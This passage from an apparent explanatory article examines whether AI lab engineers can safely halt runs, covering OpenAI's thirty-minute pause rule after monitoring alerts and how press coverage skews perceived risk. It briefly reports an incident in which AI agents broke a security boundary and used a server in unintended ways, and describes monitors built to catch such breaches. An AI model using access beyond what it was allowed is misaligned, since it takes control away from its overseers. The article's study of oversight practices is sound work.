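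Anthropic insisted in August that its safety measures were strong enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Its August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Both companies were therefore willing to stop valuable work once their leaders accepted there was a problem, but this is weaker evidence of how they would treat an employee who stopped the work before the leaders agreed.

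### OpenAI's thirty-minute rule

OpenAI has since changed what it expects of staff who receive an alert. When its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. According to the technical report, the people paged may also end the experiments, and OpenAI is building a way to stop evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

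This rule would have helped the example engineer. She could not quickly tell whether her alert was real, so her team would have been expected to stop the run, even though a monitoring fault was four times as likely as an escape. A manager would find it hard to call that an overreaction. On June 27, a similar rule would have required the on-call staff to show that the alert was false, but they found agents using a server in ways nobody had intended.

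OpenAI tested the system's monitoring by replaying the July incident. Constantin reported that the new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours in advance. The replay couldn't test how tired people would respond to a page at 2 a.m.

The rule also doesn't cover some of the engineer's risks. It applies when the monitoring system pages a team, so an employee who becomes suspicious for some other reason has less to rely on. The team is expected to pause, but the published rule includes no guarantee that nobody will suffer for a mistaken pause. In August, OpenAI still listed "decision rights" among the things it needed to clarify, including who may pause or terminate activity and who may approve a restart. Until it does, an engineer can't be sure she has permission to stop a run.

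### How publicity distorts the picture

These cases became public because something dramatic happened, such as a researcher losing her job or resigning with a warning about human extinction. Reporters seldom hear about an engineer who stops a run at night, finds a mislabelled server and is thanked by her manager the next morning.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 AI employees each halt one run in a year and their employers punish four of them. Three of the four go to the press, while only two of the other 196 halts become public. People who follow the news would see three punishments for five halts, a rate of 60 percent, when the true rate is 2 percent. With the engineer's figures, the expected loss from a halt is $85,000 at the true rate but $2.55 million at the apparent one. Staff who know only what the news reports may therefore be far more afraid of halting a run than they need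 to be.

Publicity can also make halting an operation look safer than it is. An employee who signs a confidential settlement or a restrictive exit agreement may never speak publicly about what happened, and a bad performance rating or a missed promotion rarely makes the news. Nobody knows how many cases of each kind stay hidden, so the public record could overstate or understate the danger.

Failures to halt are even harder to count. The public knows about the advice of June 27 because an attack followed and OpenAI investigated it. Staff may have been right to leave a run alone after hundreds of other alerts, and may have been wrong but lucky after others. The June decision therefore can't show that AI staff are generally too slow to stop.

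The petition is better evidence of how widespread the concern is, because it includes people who kept their jobs. But signing with more than a thousand colleagues is much less risky than stopping a run alone, and many signatories might therefore be unwilling to stop one.

The companies already hold much of the missing evidence. Their system logs can show which accounts stopped runs, and their personnel files can show what happened to the account holders afterwards. If a company published yearly totals of halts, false alarms and later dismissals, its engineers could replace the invented 10 percent with a real figure.
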